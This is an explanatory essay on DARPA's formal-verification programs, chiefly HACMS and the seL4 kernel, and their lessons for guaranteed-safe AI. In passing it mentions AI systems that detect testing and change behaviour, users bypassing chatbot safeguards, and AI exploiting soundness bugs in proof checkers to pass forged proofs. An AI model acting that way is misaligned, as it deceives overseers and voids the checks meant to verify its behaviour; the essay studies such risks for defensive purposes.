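# Lessons from defense verification programs for provable AI safety

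## DARPA programs, formal verification and guaranteed-safe AI

Researchers in provable AI safety want mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do, whereas developers today rely mostly on tests. Their main tool is formal verification, which means showing with a machine-checked proof that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Since 2012, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, has run programs aimed at proving software secure, automating bug repair and assuring machines that contain neural networks. Civilian efforts to build AI with safety guarantees, above all the UK's £59m Safeguarded AI programme, have borrowed DARPA's methods and some of its people.

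### A proof about a small program

Binary search finds a target entry in a sorted list. The program keeps two markers, *low* and *high*, at the ends of the range where the target could still be. It reads the entry halfway between them, at position *mid* = (*low* + *high*) / 2, rounded down. It then discards the half that cannot hold the target and repeats until it finds the target or has nothing left to search.

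A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For a list of *n* entries, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, a useful specification is that the program reads only positions between 0 and *n* − 1. Attackers can exploit programs that break this rule. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) cite Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used cryptographic library that lacked such a check, which let attackers steal secret keys without leaving a trace.

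The proof uses induction to show that *low* ≥ 0 and *high* ≤ *n* − 1 at the start of every pass. This is true at first, when *low* is 0 and *high* is *n* − 1. Suppose it is true at the start of a later pass. The pass goes ahead only if *low* ≤ *high*, and the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, lies between them, so 0 ≤ *low* ≤ *mid* ≤ *high* ≤ *n* − 1 and the read is legal. The program then either raises *low* to *mid* + 1 or lowers *high* to *mid* − 1, and the claim still holds in both cases. Every read therefore stays inside the list, whatever its length, which no number of tests could establish.

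In his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, the computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct and tested it. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it contained a bug. The same bug had been in Bloch's own version, in the standard Java library, for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

The error occurs when the sum of *low* and *high* is too large to store. Java, like many languages, stores an ordinary whole number in 32 bits, so it can't exceed 2,147,483,647. In a search for something in the upper half of a list of 1.5 billion entries, *low* is 750,000,000 and *high* is 1,499,999,999 on the second pass. Their sum, 2,249,999,999, does not fit and wraps around to −2,044,967,297. Halving that gives position −1,022,483,648. Java then stops with an error, while a C program reads outside the list, with unpredictable results.

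The induction is still valid. It covers whole numbers of any size, and applying it to a real computer assumes that the computer's numbers behave the same way. That assumption was harmless in the 1980s, when nobody had lists of a billion entries. A machine checker would also have accepted the proof, unless the person setting up the problem had modeled 32-bit arithmetic. Writing the line as *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2 prevents the overflow. But one of the other fixes Bloch first offered, for C programs, relied on behavior that the C standard leaves undefined, and he corrected it in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia noticed.

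A valid proof can also be of little use if the specification is too weak. A program that reads nothing and always answers "not found" obeys the rule about positions. A stronger specification, functional correctness, rules this program out by requiring that a program return the entry's position if the entry is there and report its absence if it is not. Stronger specifications take more effort to prove. According to Fisher and colleagues, automatic type checks take the least effort and scale to as much code as people can write, but establish only simple properties. Interactive proof assistants take the most effort and could deliver full functional correctness, but in 2017 they needed PhD-level experts and reached programs of about 100,000 lines.

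### What remains to trust

A proof's guarantee about a running program depends on a compiler, a processor, usually an operating system, and the proof checker. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the proved property to hold in practice. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to work by Rushby in 1981. It divides the trusted computing base into formal models of components such as the processor, components that nobody has modeled, and the tools that check the proofs. The compiler in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) depends on one of each: the official description of Arm processors, an unverified linker (the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program), and the HOL4 proof checker.

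Verified software usually fails in the parts its proof doesn't cover or in the proof's assumptions. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does, provided the source program has no undefined behavior (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*). A C program that reads outside its list has undefined behavior, so the theorem guarantees nothing about Bentley's search on a very long list. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including CompCert, after testing them with random programs. According to Fisher and colleagues, CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which nobody had verified at the time, and in its model of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, although Regehr had found such errors in every other compiler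 he tested.

A 2026 test had a similar result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a proof assistant. One of the main theorems is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for anything under a gigabyte. About 105 million automated trials found no memory errors in the proved code. They did find a crash in the archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about, and a memory overflow in Lean's own runtime, where adding 24 to a very large number produced a small one, the same kind of mistake Bentley had made forty years earlier.

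The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, publish the assumptions behind their proofs. *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as described, and devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The developers consider the list an advantage because reviewers can concentrate on a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code, which seems right as long as someone does review those items.

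They also thought it very unlikely that their proof checker was wrong, and told worried readers to look at the other assumptions first. Events in 2026 gave some reason to reconsider, at least for Lean (seL4 relies mainly on a different checker). *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explained that Lean's core would accept a proof that 0 = 1 until its developers fixed it in July. A forged mathematical result that used the flaw also got past a second, independently written checker. In September, Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a bogus proof that exploited an option which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted computing base. Lean's core was sound in that case, and printing the proof's axioms revealed the trick.

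Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". These bugs are a minor concern in ordinary software work, since honest engineers rarely exploit one by accident, but a serious concern if the proof was written by an AI system that people have reason to distrust.

### How a DARPA program runs

DARPA was created in 1958, partly in response to Sputnik. It runs no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), its 100 program managers oversee roughly $3 billion a year and spend it mainly on contracts, with industry doing 62% of the work and universities 18% in 2020.

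A DARPA program manager designs a time-limited research program, selects its teams and can redirect or end their work. Managers usually stay three to five years, and their badges show their departure date (DARPA, 2016). To start a program, a manager has to answer a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the 1970s, including what the program is trying to do, who cares, what it will cost, and what the "mid-term and final 'exams'" will be. Once the director approves, the manager has unusual freedom. Ranka, who managed DARPA programs from 2008 to 2013, likens the job in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* to being chief executive, technical head and finance head at once, with DARPA's leadership as the board. Managers can choose whether to consult outside reviewers about proposals, whereas their counterparts at the National Science Foundation must consult them.

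Managers set tests called go/no-go milestones before the work begins, and a project that fails one can lose its funding. Programs commonly run in phases with a test at the end of each. HACMS, the vehicle-software program that Fisher and colleagues describe, had three 18-month phases.

In DARPA programs, several teams usually work on the same challenge problem, and a different team evaluates their work. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA manager from 2017 to 2023, described one arrangement in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. He divided a program into technical areas and reserved one for a single team that built the shared test bed, designed the experiments and ran the evaluations. DARPA's speech and language research has used common tests since 1987, according to the abstract of a 2011 talk at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The tests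 began as a guard against fraud and turned out to be a good way for researchers to compare methods. In security programs, the evaluator is often a red team, an independent group paid to attack a system and report what it finds. The blue team builds and verifies the system.

Exams set in advance can become outdated. Elliott spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on software for extracting causal knowledge from text, then removed it once large language models could do the job as well or better. He could do this quickly because he had freedom as a manager.

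A program generally stops when it reaches its planned end, as the National Research Council's *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005) observes, and past spending on a topic does not entitle it to a successor program. Results survive if a transition customer, an organization outside the program, adopts them. Ranka estimates that five or ten programs in a hundred meet their goals and reach users. The military gives DARPA a nearby customer with a great deal of money. Elliott thinks this advantage matters, and a civilian agency may lack it.

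### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, brings these two traditions into AI safety. It argues that tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Tests also cannot easily expose a system that recognizes when it is being tested and adjusts its behavior. The paper concludes that a safety-critical AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, and that its developers should carry the burden of producing one.

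Guaranteed-safe AI bases its guarantee on three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes, by a proof or a probability bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The definition also includes two requirements that are absent from ordinary program verification. The specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

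The authors rank versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data (0) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Verified abstractions of physical law (4); no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds (5) |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None (0); the intuitions of human judges (1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything people might want, in all contexts (7) |
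| Verifier (0–10) | None (0); ad hoc tests (1) | Automated attack with generated inputs (4–5); coverage that becomes complete only in unlimited time (6–7) | Known coverage after a finite run (8); a sound bound on the probability of failure (9); a proof short enough for people to check (10) |

"Guaranteed" therefore covers claims of varying strength. The definition includes asymptotic guarantees, which hold only as computation grows without limit, but under the same framework strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A mathematical proof that the system never fails belongs at level 9, and even that proof applies only within the world model.

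For some tasks, this approach is the same as program verification. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that translates code from C to Rust. The specification requires that both versions behave alike and that the Rust version lack certain kinds of security hole. The world model consists of the permitted inputs and a threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do. For the binary search, the world model would include the size of the machine's numbers. Other examples are household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilizing the climate, where the world model has to contain people, bodies or the atmosphere, and a word like "harm" needs a formal definition.

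The paper calculates how an imperfect world model weakens a safety proof in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because the proof does not supply it.

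Critics can object that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model only makes explicit. Both points are fair. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because the AI needs to foresee only one route to its goal, while a verifier has to account for all of them.

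The guaranteed-safe AI framework allows for its world model being wrong. A runtime monitor, a small program that checks a system while it operates, can check for signs that the assumptions have failed and hand control to a simpler backup. If the verifier can approve each output, nobody needs to understand the neural network that produced it. It is therefore important to separate the learned component, whose behavior comes from training, from the surrounding software, which includes the operating system, communications, monitors and backups. A proof about the surrounding software may be feasible even when a proof about the learned component is not.

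The paper listed Dalrymple's affiliation as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the British agency that funds Safeguarded AI, so the framework soon had a budget and deadlines. By then, DARPA had spent more than a decade paying teams to prove properties of working machines and, in some programs, paying others to break them. How much of what DARPA learned applies to a system whose behavior comes from training, and whose specification may have to describe the world outside the computer?

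## HACMS: proving properties of vehicle software and attacking the result

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) ran from August 2012 to the spring of 2017 to find out whether formal verification could stop hackers from taking over military vehicles. Researchers had already verified the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler. Fisher and colleagues, the program's three managers, describe both as crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS.

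DARPA funded an Air Team and a Ground Team. The Air Team had $18 million for four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group behind seL4. Trustworthy Systems was on the Air Team with Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the University of Minnesota and the software company Galois. The red team came from Draper Laboratory, Oxford University and Assured Information Security, a firm that tests computer systems by breaking into them. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team sat in on design meetings.

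### Two aircraft and a stated attacker

HACMS paired experimental vehicles with transition vehicles. The Air Team's experimental vehicle was a hobbyist quadcopter with open-source software, which every researcher could inspect and change. Its transition vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots, and only people at Boeing had access to it. Researchers tried each technique on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied it to the helicopter. This let researchers improve the helicopter without access to it, and tested whether engineers who didn't specialize in verification could use the tools.

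The threat model assumed that attackers had complete knowledge of the design and source code but no physical access, and that the hardware worked correctly. The emphasis was on remote attacks because, as Fisher and colleagues explain, one remote attack can hit many vehicles across a wide area, whereas a physical attack of the same size takes far more resources.

The Air Team made two further assumptions, which Cofer, Gacek and colleagues set out in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. An authorized user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because designers should not decide in advance what a military operator may do. Attackers can always jam the radio link or flood it with messages, because nobody can keep them off the spectrum. The team therefore could not require every genuine command to arrive, but it could require the aircraft to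 reject unauthorized commands and to behave sensibly when it lost contact.

The red team first spent six weeks attacking the unmodified vehicles, and by February 2013 it had found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. It compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory errors in components from other suppliers. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2018) reports that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to attack, according to *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website.

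### Phase 1: new software for the quadcopter

The quadcopter's original software was a single block with no internal barriers. The Air Team moved it to a slightly more powerful processor, then replaced the software piece by piece. Galois wrote much of the new code, including the flight control, in Ivory, a restricted language it designed for the project, which compiles to C. An Ivory program cannot request more memory while it runs, do arithmetic on memory addresses, or use a list whose length is not fixed in advance. C allows all of these, and they often cause memory errors. An Ivory version of Bentley's binary search might still return a wrong answer, but it could not read memory outside the list.

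A companion language, Tower, described which tasks ran at the same time and how they exchanged data. Its compiler generated the code that connected the tasks and a formal model of the system's architecture. A tool called AGREE then proved properties of that model. Each component in the model has a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees. AGREE tries to prove that if every component keeps its contract, the whole system keeps its own. If the proof fails, the tool gives an example of how the system's contract could be broken. Engineers can repeat this at every level of the design, but at the lowest level they need other evidence that the code for each task keeps its contract. Cofer and colleagues count thorough testing as acceptable evidence, so a system-wide proof can depend partly on tests.

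After 16 months, about 80,000 of the quadcopter's roughly 100,000 lines of code were high-assurance, and the Air Team had proved three properties of the whole system: the software was memory-safe, it dropped every message that was malformed or lacked valid authentication, and every well-formed, authenticated message that reached the aircraft would eventually take effect at the motor controller. The third property matters because an aircraft that ignored all messages would satisfy the second. The three properties don't cover how well the quadcopter flew, and it still lacked about a fifth of its satellite-guided navigation.

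The red team then had another six weeks with the full source code and could not break in by radio. A penetration tester at DARPA said the aircraft was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), describes a replay attack on an early version of the quadcopter's communication software, which Draper's analysts found while preparing a formal model. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. The copy is well-formed and passes authentication unless the receiver can recognize old messages, so a rule against malformed and unauthenticated messages does not necessarily exclude it. A person found the flaw first, and Draper then showed that its verification tools could also find it. Draper's detailed example of its own proofs about Ivory code was a program that blinks an LED, which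 suggests how little of the autopilot an independent team could check mathematically.

### Phase 2: attackers inside the aircraft

Few organizations can replace all the software in an existing vehicle, so in Phase 2 the Air Team added unverified software to the quadcopter. It gave the quadcopter two computers, as on the helicopter. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable, and the mission computer communicated with the ground station and managed the camera. On the mission computer, seL4 kept the security-critical code in one partition and ordinary Linux in another. Linux ran a vision program that drew boxes around objects of a chosen color and sent video to the ground.

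seL4 keeps partitions apart by controlling what each program can refer to. A program can use an object such as a block of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and the permitted actions. The kernel stores these tokens itself, so programs cannot forge them. Klein and colleagues rely on two theorems about this scheme. According to the first, authority confinement, no program ever gains more authority than the access policy gives it. According to the second, integrity, no program can change data unless the policy allows it to.

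Suppose the Linux partition's only outside authority is the right to send messages to the encryption component. An attacker with root access (full administrator control) can do anything within Linux, but Linux still has only that one right. Authority confinement prevents the attacker from acquiring another, and integrity limits the attacker's direct effect outside the partition to delivering those messages.

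The Air Team wanted four guarantees for the mission computer. Only authenticated commands from the ground station should reach the flight computer, no other messages should reach it, the encryption keys should stay secret, and the camera software should have no influence on flight. In the design, only the encryption component held the keys and only it had a connection toward the flight computer. The guarantees therefore depended on seL4 enforcing the connections and on the encryption component working correctly.

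They also depended on someone setting up the connections as designed. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one mistake could open a path the design forbids. The seL4 developers used a tool called CAmkES, which takes a description of the architecture and generates the configuration, along with a machine-checked proof that the configuration matches the description.

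At the end of the phase, the red team again failed to break in remotely. The program then gave the team root access to the Linux partition, which let it run any code there. After six weeks, the team had neither escaped from the partition nor disrupted either aircraft's operation. In one test, it attacked from on board while the quadcopter was flying. The attack destroyed the vision program, but the quadcopter kept flying. The helicopter had flown with seL4 in July 2015, 18 months earlier than planned, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

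This is strong evidence for the isolation, because the attackers started from a position that real attackers would have to work hard to reach. The result doesn't show whether the vision program worked. seL4 isolated that program, but nobody verified the program itself or specified what it should recognize, so every theorem would still have held if it had drawn its boxes around the wrong objects.

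### Phase 3: a geofence and a flight under attack

In Phase 3, the Air Team added a verified geofence to both aircraft. A geofence is a runtime monitor that overrides other commands when a vehicle is about to leave a permitted area, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary bug. On the helicopter, the team proved the functional correctness of the geofence and of the code that determines whether the aircraft is on the ground, and used seL4 to protect both from tampering. Boeing replaced the flight-control software's outer loops and its input and output components with Ivory code. Researchers also began to study how the methods might help other military systems.

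In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew a routine mission around nearby hills while under cyberattack. One attack came from an infected USB device in a socket that maintenance staff used for data logging. The virus was meant to spread from the logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. The other attack came from camera software that, in the scenario, the supplier had delivered with malicious code in it. That code was meant to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

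These scenarios went beyond the original threat model, since a disloyal maintenance worker with a USB device has physical access. The flight provides less evidence than the six-week assessments because it tested two particular attacks, while the assessments let the red team look for its own. The helicopter's safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and take over, so the risk was smaller than DARPA suggests when it writes that it was confident enough to risk the lives of two test pilots.

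### Retrofitting the helicopter in four steps

Boeing's engineers did the work on the helicopter, with some help from the researchers. They started with a mission computer that ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. Klein and colleagues give a slightly simplified account of the process in four steps and compare it to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes.

The engineers first put the whole system, unchanged, into one virtual machine (a simulated computer that can run its own operating system) on top of seL4. This adds no security, because an attacker who gets in can still reach everything, but it makes the next step possible. Boeing had done this by the end of Phase 1.

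Engineers then split the software into several virtual machines, with narrow channels between them. In the simplified example, one virtual machine communicates with the ground station, another handles camera-based navigation, and a small separate component gives both access to the network. Engineers can repeat this step until the partitions are small enough. Smaller partitions contain an attack better, but they require more re-engineering and increase the time spent passing messages.

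In the third step, the engineers rewrote the most important parts to run directly on seL4. This removed Linux, a large operating system, and all its flaws from the code that an attacker could use against those parts. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management software in Ivory and left the camera and WiFi software, which they expected to have vulnerabilities, on Linux.

The last step is to assess the whole system using the evidence for each part and for the barriers between the parts. The accounts by Klein, Cofer, Fisher and their colleagues describe the final helicopter as follows.

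| Software | Evidence that it works | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Proof that the code meets its specification | The partitions no longer contain an attack |
| Encryption, ground-station link and mission manager | Ivory's guarantee of memory safety, without a full proof of correct behavior | Unauthorized commands might reach the flight computer |
| Network component | Careful programming in ordinary C | An attacker can alter messages, but encryption should expose the change |
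| Camera software on Linux | None | The mission manager receives false data, which it tries to filter out |
| VxWorks, the flight computer's commercial operating system | No formal proof | The helicopter might lose control, though outsiders cannot reach this computer directly |
| Geofence | Proof of functional correctness | The helicopter might leave its permitted area |

The flight computer had to keep VxWorks because of its hardware. The Air Team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The verified kernel on the mission computer thus protected the unverified one on the flight computer. This arrangement saved a great deal of work but made the mission computer's defenses more important.

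### What nobody proved

No one had formally proved that the helicopter as a whole was secure. Klein and colleagues had proofs about the kernel, its configuration and some of the code that passes messages between components, but they argued from those proofs to the security of the aircraft without machine checking. The proofs about individual parts also had gaps. The proof that the system starts in the right configuration covered a precise model of the start-up program but not its actual code. The communication proofs covered one of the three ways in which components could exchange data. Most of the tool that assembled the final software had no proof at all. Klein and colleagues thought a complete proof was feasible, and pointed out that the start-up proof alone exceeded what the highest level of a standard security certification requires.

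The method is also limited to properties that the architecture can enforce, which in practice means rules about which component can affect which. More proof work of the same kind would not remove this limit. An engineer can establish that the camera software never receives the encryption keys by checking the connections, without reading the camera software's code. But whether a vehicle will stop before it hits a wall depends on what its components compute, so checking their connections is not enough. Klein and colleagues expect diminishing returns when a property depends on many trusted components or on large ones, or when the architecture changes during operation.

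The claims excluded several kinds of attack from the start. seL4's proofs do not cover timing channels, in which attackers can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The Air Team excluded jamming and assumed that its encryption was strong and correctly implemented.

It also assumed that authorized commands were legitimate, which leaves an aircraft exposed if someone takes over its ground station. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor et al., 2025) collects examples from widely used autopilots. In one, researchers made a drone release its parachute while it was climbing, because the software did not check the conditions in its manual. In another, the ground station can raise the limit on pitch rate to 1,800 degrees per second, although 221 is enough to crash the aircraft with certain other settings. Each message in these attacks is well-formed and authenticated,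 so the properties proved in HACMS would not stop the attacks.

Amorim and colleagues write that HACMS did not consider such attacks, which is a little unfair, since Cofer and colleagues state the assumption and give a reason for it. As a remedy, Amorim and colleagues keep the HACMS design and add a runtime monitor that checks whether each command is safe in the circumstances. seL4 separates the monitor from the network software, so an attacker who has taken over a network driver cannot bypass it. The monitor requires someone to specify which commands are safe and when, a decision the Air Team had left to the operator.

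### "Yet to be successfully hacked"

After describing the helicopter flight, DARPA's case study says the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* repeats the phrase and also claims that proving software does what it should, and nothing it shouldn't, "implies someone cannot hack it". Rockwell Collins made a similar claim during the program's last year, telling Aviation Today for *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) that its tools used mathematical reasoning "to ensure the absence of vulnerabilities" that attackers could exploit.

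Draper's report supports part of this. The red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the formally verified components it assessed in the final phase. Draper, whose job was to break the vehicles, judged that they resisted most forms of attack to a degree "rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

But the same report states that vulnerabilities remained at the end, some of them caused by weak specifications. The red team got one of the aircraft, which Draper does not name, to violate its geofence, because the specification did not match what people intuitively wanted from a geofence. It also found a way to crash a ground vehicle into obstacles, because the design relied on a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could brake. In guaranteed-safe AI terms, the world model was wrong. Other problems came from non-expert users, who could believe that a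 tool guaranteed more than it did.

The red team's most serious finding was that nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles had a corresponding critical vulnerability in the final ones. Much of communications security had been out of scope since early in the program, and Draper stresses that nobody had claimed to prove the cryptography secure. Still, the guarantee that an aircraft drops unauthenticated messages does not protect it from an attacker who can defeat the authentication.

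Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft, and they quote Draper's praise but not the list of remaining problems. Their statement is hard to reconcile with Draper's unless they left out whatever the program had ruled out of scope. The communications flaws might all have been on the ground vehicles, but Draper's wording makes that unlikely.

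In May 2016, Aviation Today (2016) reported that the red team had not managed to break into anything HACMS had developed. According to Draper, though, the assessments at the end of each phase and regular work with the blue teams uncovered many additional vulnerabilities, which the blue teams then removed. The final vehicles therefore owed their security to four years of expert attack as well as to proofs, and the program had no comparison vehicle that underwent the same attacks without the proofs.

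On August 6, 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone there to attack it. Nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The hackers could do as they liked with the camera software, as the design allowed, but they could not get from there to the flight commands. DARPA had disabled the aircraft's ability to fly to comply with safety rules. Gernot Heiser (2021), who worked on seL4, announced that the kernel had "defeated the hackers comprehensively". The result agrees with the red team's findings on isolation, but it is hard to give it much weight without knowing how many people tried or for how long.

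DARPA's phrase is therefore fair if "hacked" means breaking out of a partition or taking over a re-engineered aircraft by a route the program had agreed to defend. Most readers will understand the word more broadly. An attacker who sends a drone outside its geofence has made it do something its owner wanted to prevent, even if the software met its specification.

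## seL4: what a complete proof cost, and what AI has changed

The HACMS aircraft could confine an attacker because researchers in Australia had already proved the seL4 kernel correct. Their proof is now the usual benchmark for the cost of verification, but the published figures differ in what they include.

### Person-years and lines

According to the developers' own breakdown, reported by Fisher and colleagues, designing and implementing the kernel took 2 person-years, proving it correct took 11, and research and improvements to the proof tools took another 9. Most of the totals cited elsewhere are sums of these numbers. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) both give 20 person-years, which covers the proof and the tools. A table in the HACMS paper gives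 13, which covers the proof and the design. All three numbers add up to 22, so any higher total has to include later work, most likely the security proofs that the developers added after proving the kernel correct.

Which figure to use depends on what someone wants to build. Another small kernel could reuse the existing tools, and Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues estimated in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that its proof would take only 6 person-years. For a kind of system that nobody has verified before, 20 person-years is the better guide, because somebody will have to build new tools.

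The line counts differ too. The figure of 20 person-years usually appears with 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, a ratio of 23 to 1. Fisher and colleagues give 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof, or 48 to 1. The smaller counts date from 2009, and the larger ones probably include the later proofs about security and the compiled code. If so, dividing 480,000 lines by 11 person-years overstates the developers' productivity by more than a factor of two.

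Verification also made seL4 slightly slower. The kernel takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for a comparable unverified kernel. Fisher and colleagues argue that verified code isn't inherently slow. Programmers speed up software by adding special code paths for common cases, but each path needs its own proof, so verification teams stop adding them once the software is fast enough.

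### Why a kernel costs more than a compiler

The HACMS paper compares eight verified systems. The last column below divides the lines of code and proof by the effort.

| System | Lines of code and proof | Person-years | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 + 480,000 | 13 | 38,000 |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 in all | 3 | 14,000 |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 in all | under 5 | over 4,800 |
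| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 + 18,500 | 1 | 20,500 |
| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 + 14,400 | not given | – |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 + 10,000 | under 2 | over 5,000 |
| Nucleus garbage collector | 6,000 in all | 0.75 | 8,000 |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 in all | 0.5 | 11,000 |

Fisher and colleagues call seL4 something of an outlier because of its high overhead. The kernel needed much more proof per line of code than CompCert did, but its developers produced proof at a similar rate. Based on the 2009 line counts, they wrote about 16,000 lines per person-year, close to the figures for CompCert and CertiKOS. CompCert's proofs are about eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), while seL4's were already 23 times as long as the kernel in 2009.

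The HACMS paper offers two explanations. A compiler has a short specification, since the code it produces only has to behave as the source program does. A kernel needs a longer one, which has to cover what each operation does to memory, running programs and permissions in every state the system can reach.

The other explanation is modularity. CompCert translates a program in more than ten independent passes, and its author could prove them correct one at a time. In a microkernel, nearly every operation touches the same data. If one operation relies on a fact about that data, such as "no two programs own this block of memory", the developers have to prove that every other operation keeps it true.

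Fisher and colleagues also suggest that robustness may account for some of the difference, since most of the other systems in the table were research prototypes. That can't explain the gap with CompCert, which is a commercial product.

In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), Matichuk and colleagues looked for a rule behind such differences. They analyzed 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof between them. They measured a statement's size by counting the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly. Proof length grew roughly with the square of that size. The same group had earlier found that effort grows in proportion to proof length, so a statement twice as large should take about four times the effort to prove.

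This gives a rough idea of how much effort modularity saves. If a system divides into ten independent parts, each with a specification of size *s*, the proofs take about 10 × *s*² units of effort. If the parts are so interdependent that they need a single specification of size 10*s*, the effort is (10*s*)², or 100 × *s*², ten times as much for the same amount of code. Real systems fall in between, and all the data came from a single proof assistant, Isabelle. Still, the rule suggests that estimating the effort for a large program by scaling up from a small verified one in proportion to length will give a figure that is much too low.

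### What changes to the kernel cost

A proof covers one version of a program, and Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues recorded how much work it took to re-verify theirs after changes. A new system call that combined a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts and memory management for Arm processors changed 12% of the existing prototype code and added another 37%, and re-verification took 1.5 to 2 person-years. The worst case was a new kind of single-use permission. It affected less than 5% of the code but broke facts that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Repairing the proofs took about one person-year, or 17% of the effort spent until then. At a flat rate of 1.1 person-years per thousand lines, it would have taken at most half a person-year.

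The kernel's users are still waiting for some proofs. Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of this work, finished verifying seL4's real-time features in June 2026, but only for RISC-V processors, and it still has to port the proof to 64-bit Arm. The company calls the milestone "years in the making" because the features involved wide-ranging changes to the kernel. On 64-bit Arm, the ordinary kernel had its correctness proof in 2024, its integrity proof in 2025 and its confidentiality proof in August 2026, so someone who adopted it on that processor in 2024 waited about two years for all three.

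Such costs are easier to justify for a kernel than for most software, because every system built on it benefits. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* argues that developers can now build high-assurance systems on seL4 for less than traditional testing would cost. This claim applies to systems that reuse the finished proof and get their security from the architecture, but not to new components that someone has to verify from scratch.

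### What a small team could prove by hand in six weeks

The seL4 figures of 11 person-years for 10,000 lines, or 1.1 person-years per thousand lines, give a baseline for judging new results. Safeguarded AI ran six-week sprints in 2026. At the seL4 rate, a team of two to four people would verify about 210 to 420 lines of code in six weeks, which is 12 to 24 person-weeks of work, or 0.23 to 0.46 person-years.

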